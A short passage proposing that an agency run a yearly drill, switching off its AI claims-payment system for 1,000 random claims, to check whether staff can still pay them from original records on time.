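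An agency could run a yearly drill to test whether it can still go back to paying claims without its AI system. It could switch the system off for 1,000 randomly chosen claims and have staff pay them using the original records. If the staff can't finish before the next payment is due, the agency depends on the system more than it should.
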